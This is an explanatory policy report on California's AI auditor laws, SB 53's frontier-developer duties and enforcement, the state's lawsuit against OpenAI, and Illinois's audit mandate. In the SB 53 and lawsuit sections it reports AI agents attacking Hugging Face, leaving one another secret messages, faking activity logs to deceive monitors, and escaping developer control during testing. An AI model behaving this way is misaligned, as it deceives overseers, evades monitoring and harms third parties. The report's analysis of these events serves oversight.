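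The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis strongly criticized this immunity. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The analysis also argued that certified companies would have little reason to keep looking for dangers, and that competing certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, had told the committee that perhaps only a handful of organizations could qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them.

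McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the person suing could rebut this with evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee still held the bill in May 2025.

The second version, dated January 5, 2026, dropped the presumption, which trial lawyers and consumer groups had objected to most. It also replaced the Attorney General with an eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission, probably in response to the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for technical judgments. The private bodies, now called IVOs, would still have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

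The third version of the bill, dated June 16, 2026, also removed certification. A seven-member commission would instead write two levels of standards: "minimum compliance standards" for checking AI against state law, and "advanced safety standards" for AI that went well beyond the law's requirements. IVOs would apply the advanced standards, which made them "effectively super-auditors", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By then McNerney had partnered with Bauer-Kahan so that her registry would list the auditors and his commission would write the standards. Amendments in July added the clause on audits in court, which the committee described as a response to stakeholders.

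The commission drew new objections. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. It also asked whether the standards would go through California's normal rulemaking process, which requires public notice and comment. The Department of Technology warned that the commission's work would overlap with the department's own task of recommending updates to the definitions in SB 53. In an August analysis, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the ongoing cost would probably be tens of millions of dollars.

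On August 24 lawmakers removed the commission and both levels of standards from the bill and gave the remaining work to GovOps. Cost and overlap were probably the main reasons. The change removed much of the bill's substance, because the state will no longer write its own standards for judging how safe an AI system is. Instead, it will set criteria for the people who make that judgment and identify standards that others have written. After further amendments on August 26, the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records no votes against it in the Senate.

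### How an IVO differs from a registered auditor

Anthropic, the AI developer, wrote in its letter of support that AI audits assess the internal controls necessary for legal compliance, while IVOs "have the expertise to technically assess advanced AI models themselves". This fairly describes the qualifications in each law. But SB 813 does not define an IVO assessment or specify what its report must contain. It also does not reserve any work for IVOs, so an organization without a designation may test the same models and sell the results.

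| | Registered AI auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| How to obtain the status | File the required information and pay a fee | Apply and satisfy GovOps' criteria |
| Proof of expertise | Not required for registration | Required |
| Work that requires the status | Covered AI audits, from January 1, 2029 | None under SB 813 |
| Contents of a report to the client | Set by AB 1405 | Not set by SB 813 |
| Regular reporting to the state | Updates after material changes | Annual report to GovOps and the Legislature |
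| Loss of the status | Removal after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Suspension or termination under procedures GovOps will write |

It is unclear from the two laws whether an IVO must also register. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who "conducts a covered audit on behalf of a third party", and an IVO is one kind of AI auditor. On a literal reading, every IVO therefore conducts covered AI audits and will need to register from 2029. AB 1405's definition is wider because it also includes people whose assessments are not covered AI audits.

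Under the fourth clause of section 8898.4(a), however, SB 813 does not require an IVO to conduct audits of compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". The word "register" appears to be left over from the August 24 text, which referred to "registered" IVOs. Two days later, lawmakers changed "registered" to "designated" elsewhere but did not update this clause. If "register" here means "be designated", an organization that only tests models can become an IVO, even though the definition seems to exclude it.

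Courts normally try to give every clause of a statute some effect, and the literal definition would leave this one with almost none. The better reading is probably that the duty to register depends on the work an organization does, not on its title. An IVO that only measures how well a model can hack would not have to register. If it also checked whether the developer had followed the approval procedure in its frontier AI framework, it would be conducting a covered AI audit and would have to register, because SB 813 does not exempt IVOs from AB 1405. An IVO that tests a model and then checks whether managers acted on the results would also have to register for the second part.

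A firm that only does evaluations may still want to register, and AB 1405's wider definition seems to allow it. GovOps could help applicants by stating in the IVO criteria whether they must be on the registry, and by offering a single application for firms that want both designation and registration.

### Supporters

Fathom argued that IVOs could update their tests as the technology changed, while legislators could not keep up by rewriting statutes. It also expected specialists to set better technical criteria than a general agency would, and companies to compete for an IVO's approval, creating a "race to the top". Fathom added that other states might recognize California's IVOs, as they sometimes recognize one another's professional licenses.

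The first argument still fits the enacted law reasonably well, since GovOps must regularly review its criteria and IVOs choose their own methods. The third is weaker because it depends on customers being able to tell a demanding IVO from a lenient one, and the annual reports will not contain the results they would need to do that. If customers can't tell the difference, companies have a reason to choose a lenient IVO. The Senate Judiciary Committee had this concern about the 2025 version.

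Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced an open letter whose signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They supported the version with civil immunity, so the letter is weak evidence of their views on the enacted law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise praised the mid-2026 bill for its standing commission and advanced safety tier, both of which lawmakers later removed.

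OpenAI endorsed SB 813 together with three other California bills, citing its "overall infrastructure for independent safety assessments". Anthropic called designation a "simple but important step" toward a body of evaluators who could judge whether the most powerful models posed catastrophic risks. It added that developers should have to put in place safeguards that independent experts can evaluate, which SB 813 does not require. The law places little burden on large developers, because they can decline an assessment, and it may give them more evaluators to choose from.

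### The case that the law is premature

The Business Software Alliance remained opposed, although its letter lists OpenAI as a member. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need independent verification before regulating the verifiers. Methods still vary with the type of system and the purpose of the assessment, so an early designation scheme might favor particular tests before anyone knows whether they are the best.

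An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several California bills that lost their audit requirements before passage or failed to become law. It quoted industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, that had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle to required audits was the absence of rules about who could perform them. Lawmakers could never act if they had to wait for auditors before requiring audits and for required audits before regulating auditors. SB 813 starts with regulating auditors, which is the less burdensome step because a designation scheme that nobody uses imposes little on AI companies.

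The Alliance's point about competence is harder to answer. The bill did not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. The next day's amendments made applicants submit proof of their qualifications and required an IVO to meet the criteria, rather than be "capable of" meeting them, but added none of the four requirements the Alliance listed. GovOps can add them, though a strict rule on past experience would favor the few organizations that already evaluate frontier models.

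The Alliance also wanted California to rely on international standards, and wrote in its letter that one joint committee of international standards bodies had already published more than 20 on AI. Two clauses partly address this concern. Section 8898.1(g) directs GovOps to align its procedures and criteria with existing audit and assurance standards "to the extent practicable". Under section 8898.1(h), GovOps should also, where practicable, accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements if they satisfy California's. For example, an applicant that had recently passed an accreditation review of its staff and methods might submit that review instead of undergoing another.

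Neither clause requires GovOps to adopt an international standard or to explain why it departs from one. The reuse clause has also lost much of its purpose. When lawmakers added it in July, the state was going to write standards for audits of AI systems, and a company could have hoped to use one audit for several regimes. The enacted section mostly sets requirements for GovOps and for organizations that want to become IVOs, so the clause now does little to help AI companies.

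Other states have begun similar work, which gives some support to TechNet's warning about a "growing patchwork". Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia enacted a law in April directing a legislative commission to study an IVO framework, and Fathom later welcomed a pilot program in Connecticut. McNerney's office calls SB 813 "first-in-the-nation", which may be true of a full designation scheme but not of the idea. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would go further and have a federal center license IVOs. SB 813 does not provide for recognizing another government's IVOs, so an evaluator working nationally may have to qualify several times unless GovOps uses the alignment clause to recognize them.

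## SB 53: what frontier developers must do and how it is enforced

The two auditor laws contain no safety rules for AI companies, so an auditor at a frontier developer will mostly check compliance with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they manage the worst risks and then do what they have described, but it does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

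### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to reach that number. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine exceeds the threshold.

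A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definition is based on the computing power that this person has used or intends to use, so the act probably doesn't cover a startup that downloads another company's frontier model and adapts it with little computing power.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that threshold in 2026 takes on the fuller duties in 2027. Because affiliates count, a parent company above the threshold cannot avoid those duties by placing its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

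### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

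- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An attack that could cost its victims at most $400 million would fall below the threshold. A drop in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

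Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are narrower than the name suggests:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

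Deception is the only reportable incident that does not require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of these definitions. State officials did not consider the attack reportable, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

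That conclusion is debatable. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so it depends on the item about deception. METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, reported later in August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a way to deceive the developer's monitors. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but SB 53's exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, so a developer could reasonably have reported the episode.

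### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
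5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

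The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the change before acting on it. For example, a developer could drop a safety test from its framework on March 1, release a model without that test on March 10, and publish the new version on March 30. An auditor would therefore need the dated internal versions as well as the published one.

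Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a model card or system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

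To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's own staff does not require a transparency report. This includes experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face, as long as they stay in-house. The framework must still cover such models because several of its ten subjects concern internal use and unreleased weights.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike an outside reader, an auditor with access to the full text could check whether the redactions hide an embarrassing test result instead of a trade secret.

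### What developers must tell the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI maintained that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days afterward. An auditor who checked only whether reports went out on time would miss this weakness, so it is more useful to check whether the developer's monitoring works as its framework describes.

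Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The wording "any assessment" leaves a gap, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. Whether it had to make one depends on its own framework.

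Cal OES accepts both kinds of report through a confidential portal, according to its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their summaries of internal risk, so an auditor might be the only outsider to compare a summary with the assessment behind it.

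### False statements and whistleblowers

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The second rule could apply to a developer's claims about its own audits. Suppose an auditor found that the developer had skipped two tests its framework required. If the developer then announced that an independent audit had confirmed full compliance, that statement would probably be materially false. SB 53 would not require the developer to publish the auditor's report, but misdescribing the findings could violate the rule.

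The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. It must also notify them of their rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share each disclosure in quarterly reports to officers and directors, except those accused in the disclosure.

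San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* fairly criticizes these rules for leaving out contractors and most ordinary staff, whom early drafts covered, although section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects other employees who report legal violations. A covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer skipped a test its framework requires can report a violation of SB 53 before any harm occurs. The article therefore goes too far when it suggests that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the protection begins only after someone is hurt.

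Outside auditors normally work for the audit firm, so they probably do not qualify as the developer's covered employees. SB 53 therefore does little to protect a junior auditor who reports a client, and AB 1405 provides no specific protection either.

### Where the act mentions third parties

Two provisions deal with outside assessors. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A large developer's transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in the work on a model. Neither provision requires a developer to use outside assessors. A developer could state in its framework that it relies on its own staff, and report no outside involvement in each transparency report.

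Two other clauses help outsiders slightly. Giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can have its model tested early without first publishing a transparency report. When the Department of Technology advises on the act's thresholds, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a company or model meets them.

Lawmakers removed a stronger clause on independent audits before the bill passed. But if a developer promises in its framework that an outside organization will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, it is legally required to keep that promise, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks. The developer could later delete the promise, but would have to publish the change and justify it.

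The Hugging Face case shows how little access outsiders have without such a promise. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded, and SB 53 gave them no right to a broader investigation.

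### Which duties an auditor could test

An auditor needs a record to examine, and SB 53 creates or implies one for almost every duty it imposes. For some duties, the record alone is not enough to determine whether the developer complied.

| Duty | Who owes it | Record that would prove compliance | Could an auditor test it as a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten subjects | Large developers | Dated copy of the published framework | Yes |
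| Comply with the framework | Large developers | Depends on the framework: approvals, test results, access logs | Partly; only specific commitments are easy to test |
| Review the framework yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Large developers | Version history, review notes, published justification | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report by deployment | All; fuller report from large developers | Release log and dated reports | Yes |
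| Describe redactions and keep the full text for five years | All | Published and unredacted copies | Yes, though judging the need for a redaction takes expertise |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Assessments, summaries and proof of submission | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | All | Incident log, date of discovery, proof of submission | Yes for the procedure; deciding what qualifies takes judgment |
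| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All; large developers also about their frameworks | Public statements and the evidence for them | Partly; an auditor can test how staff check statements |
| Do not silence or punish covered employees | All | Contracts, policies, personnel files | Partly; a manager's motive is hard to establish |
| Notify covered employees of their rights | All | Workplace notices or signed acknowledgments | Yes |
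| Run an anonymous reporting channel | Large developers | Case log, monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors | Yes, if the auditor can protect anonymity |

The requirements that are easiest to check have a fixed deadline and a dated record that shows whether the developer met it. Incident reporting also has a deadline, but compliance is harder to check because an empty incident log could mean that nothing happened, that monitoring failed, or that staff interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

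### When the developer writes the rules

Compliance with the framework is the hardest duty to audit because the auditor measures the developer's conduct against a standard that the developer wrote. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum for most of them. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill as making developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer might comply by admitting that it does nothing on a subject. However, the act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that stated intentions but contained no protocols would arguably not qualify.

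How much an auditor can conclude depends on how the framework is worded. A framework might require the head of safety to sign off on every release, which is easy to check. Another might promise to withhold any model that gives a novice "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran a test and that the head of safety read the result, but judging whether the test measured meaningful help requires someone who understands both biology and model evaluation. If a framework promises only "additional safeguards as appropriate", it is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break it.

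Developers have a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks vague, because they risk a penalty each time they break a precise one and very little if it is vague. Publicity pushes them to be more precise, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a developer that weakens its own has to explain why. This pressure is probably strongest on companies that sell to cautious customers and much weaker on those whose users never read such documents.

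A vague framework also makes it easy to get a clean audit report. Two developers could receive equally favorable compliance reports even if one had promised far more than the other. A reader would have to study both frameworks before drawing any conclusion from the reports.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first public accusation in February. A watchdog group said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the accusation. An auditor's records could help settle such a dispute if it concerns what happened. If the dispute is over what a sentence in the framework means, an auditor can report how the company read that sentence before the release, but only a court can decide whether the reading was right.

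### Penalties and who can sue

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation was. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that released a model after skipping five required tests might have committed one violation or five.

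SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical safety incident would violate the act without facing a penalty under it. The Attorney General might still sue under the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. At $2,500 per violation of that law, it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

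Whistleblowers can bring their own cases. If a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can issue temporary orders while the case continues and can award attorney's fees.

No case seeking SB 53's own penalty appears to have become public since the act took effect in January 2026. Developers may be complying, or outsiders may be unable to tell. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state receives incident reports and risk summaries, but the act assigns no agency to routinely check whether developers follow their frameworks. An audit could provide evidence of whether they do, though under AB 1405 the report would go to the developer. The Attorney General could try to subpoena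 it during an investigation.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but the suit appears to rest on laws older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the rights of the community at large), but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. SB 53 could still be used in the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a violation of another statute.

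The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about the strength of its test environments and monitoring. If those policies were part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, breaking them could violate the law. Its public statements might also violate the law's rule against false statements if they concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

Bonta may have preferred the older laws for their remedies. SB 53's enforcement section provides for a civil penalty but does not mention court orders. The complaint asks for an injunction and abatement (an order to remove a nuisance), so a court could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. Suing under the older laws also avoids the argument over whether the attack was a critical safety incident, since neither law has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion.

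According to the complaint, OpenAI removes or omits some safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, though it may be a fair objection to the state's choice of which company to sue.

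Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a public prosecutor with a subpoena had this much trouble getting evidence, a private auditor could easily have more.

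The suit could also expand what auditors review. If a court decides that running dangerous tests without adequate containment is a public nuisance, developers will need containment controls to comply with state law, even if their frameworks don't require them. An audit of those controls might then count as a covered AI audit, even if the developer isn't subject to SB 53.

### Proposals to change the act

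OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the present definitions do. It would also give auditors a new control to test, because they could check how developers monitor models that nobody outside the company has used.

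The company published the request on August 21, shortly before the legislative session ended, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed in 2026. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the act's built-in update process, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has no such duty for "critical safety incident", the definition that mattered in July.

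The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the first deadline and lists no filed report. The department can only make recommendations, so the Legislature would have to vote even to change the computing threshold, and also to adopt the compulsory testing proposed in the November report to Newsom.

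### Federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The act overrides city and county rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not add its own audit requirement for those risks.

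President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn them and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that do not comply, according to San Francisco Public Press. The order did not repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

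Congress could override the act more directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill when California sued OpenAI in November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

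SB 53 also lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with rules at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal rules and then broke them would violate SB 53. An auditor would test the developer's reporting against the federal document, but the audit would still concern compliance with state law.

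Full preemption would affect the auditor laws very differently. If Congress displaced SB 53, a developer would no longer need the controls in its framework to comply with that act. Unless another California law required the same controls, anyone could audit them without joining the AB 1405 registry.

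## Compulsory frontier audits: what California dropped and Illinois adopted

SB 53 lets frontier developers decide whether anyone outside the company checks their compliance. California lawmakers twice tried to make such checks compulsory, first in a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed and then in a 2025 draft of SB 53. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. Its law copies most of SB 53's duties, so an Illinois auditor will examine much of what a California auditor would.

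### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024 would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they complied with the bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the bill's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

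An audit against those duties would have been much harder than one against SB 53. An auditor can test a shutdown mechanism by asking the developer to use it. But to decide whether a safeguard was reasonable, the auditor would have had to judge what a careful developer would have done, and could not have determined that from the company's own policies. SB 1047 would have helped auditors somewhat by creating a Board of Frontier Models within GovOps to set auditing standards. Neither of the 2026 auditor laws gives GovOps that job.

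Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 but did not cite the audit as a reason. He objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and rested on too little evidence about where AI was heading. The first objection applies indirectly to the audit, which would have covered only the developers of the largest models. But Newsom also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that penalties must be enforceable, which does not suggest that he opposed outside checks.

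### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". It reasoned that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology, so publishing what they know has limited value. It also argued that thousands of outsiders were willing to look for faults, that people from different backgrounds would find different ones, and that outsiders would have no commercial reason to go easy on developers.

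An annual compliance audit provides only part of this. It involves one firm rather than thousands of people, and it checks whether a company followed its procedures rather than what its models can do. The group also distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", and wrote that independent assessment benefits from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". By that definition, a firm that the developer chooses and pays is closer to a second party than a third. Elsewhere, the report favored "third-party verification mechanisms" that let companies show they follow good practice, which is closer to an audit. It therefore supports outside scrutiny in general more strongly than it supports the clause that lawmakers wrote a month later.

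### The clause that SB 53 lost

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 had no audit requirement. The Assembly privacy committee added one on July 16 with Wiener's agreement, then approved the bill without a dissenting vote despite what Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) called "renewed tech objections".

Each large developer would have needed an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2030. "Large" then meant annual revenue above $100 million; the enacted law set the threshold at $500 million. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its safety and security protocol, the document that later became the frontier AI framework. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the information needed for the audit, keep the final report, and send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. The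 public could not have requested the summaries, but the Attorney General would have covered them in a yearly report. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced civil penalties.

The auditor also had to determine whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. An auditor could therefore have reported that a promise of "additional safeguards as appropriate" was too vague to audit.

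The same draft would have protected some auditors who reported their clients. It would have barred developers from silencing outside organizations that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risk, or employees of those organizations. A junior auditor who took evidence of a violation to the Attorney General might well have been covered.

Lawmakers removed the audit clause and the protection for contractors in early September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 5 text, lists both deletions among "recent amendments". Lawmakers may have removed the audit clause a few days earlier, because the Legislature's analysis of the September 2 text repeats five of the six main changes the committee made in July but omits the audit.

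In a second analysis, dated September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the audit requirement first among the cuts. The same amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At a hearing that day, Wiener said he had worked with stakeholders "including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's staff and others. Neither mentioned audits, so it is unclear whether the governor's office, the companies or both wanted the clause removed.

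New York's RAISE Act, as it now stands, does not require independent audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In July 2025 the committee had cited it as a similar bill that did require them.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the one feature that sets the act apart from the California and New York laws.

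The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, so the same companies should fall under both laws.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act. That section repeats SB 53's duties on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal-use risk. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents or the whistleblower rules, because those are in sections 15 and 20. It covers incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had ignored its own incident procedure,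 but would not have to check whether a report reached the state within the 72 hours that Illinois allows.

Illinois does not license or register these auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in model evaluators. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

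Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The developer releases three models in 2028 and skips the test for one because the laboratory was busy. The auditor must report the missed test if it is a material deviation, explain why it happened, and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also state whether the developer "substantially complied" overall. The act does not define that phrase, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether two tests out of three is enough. The report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to enforce the rules.

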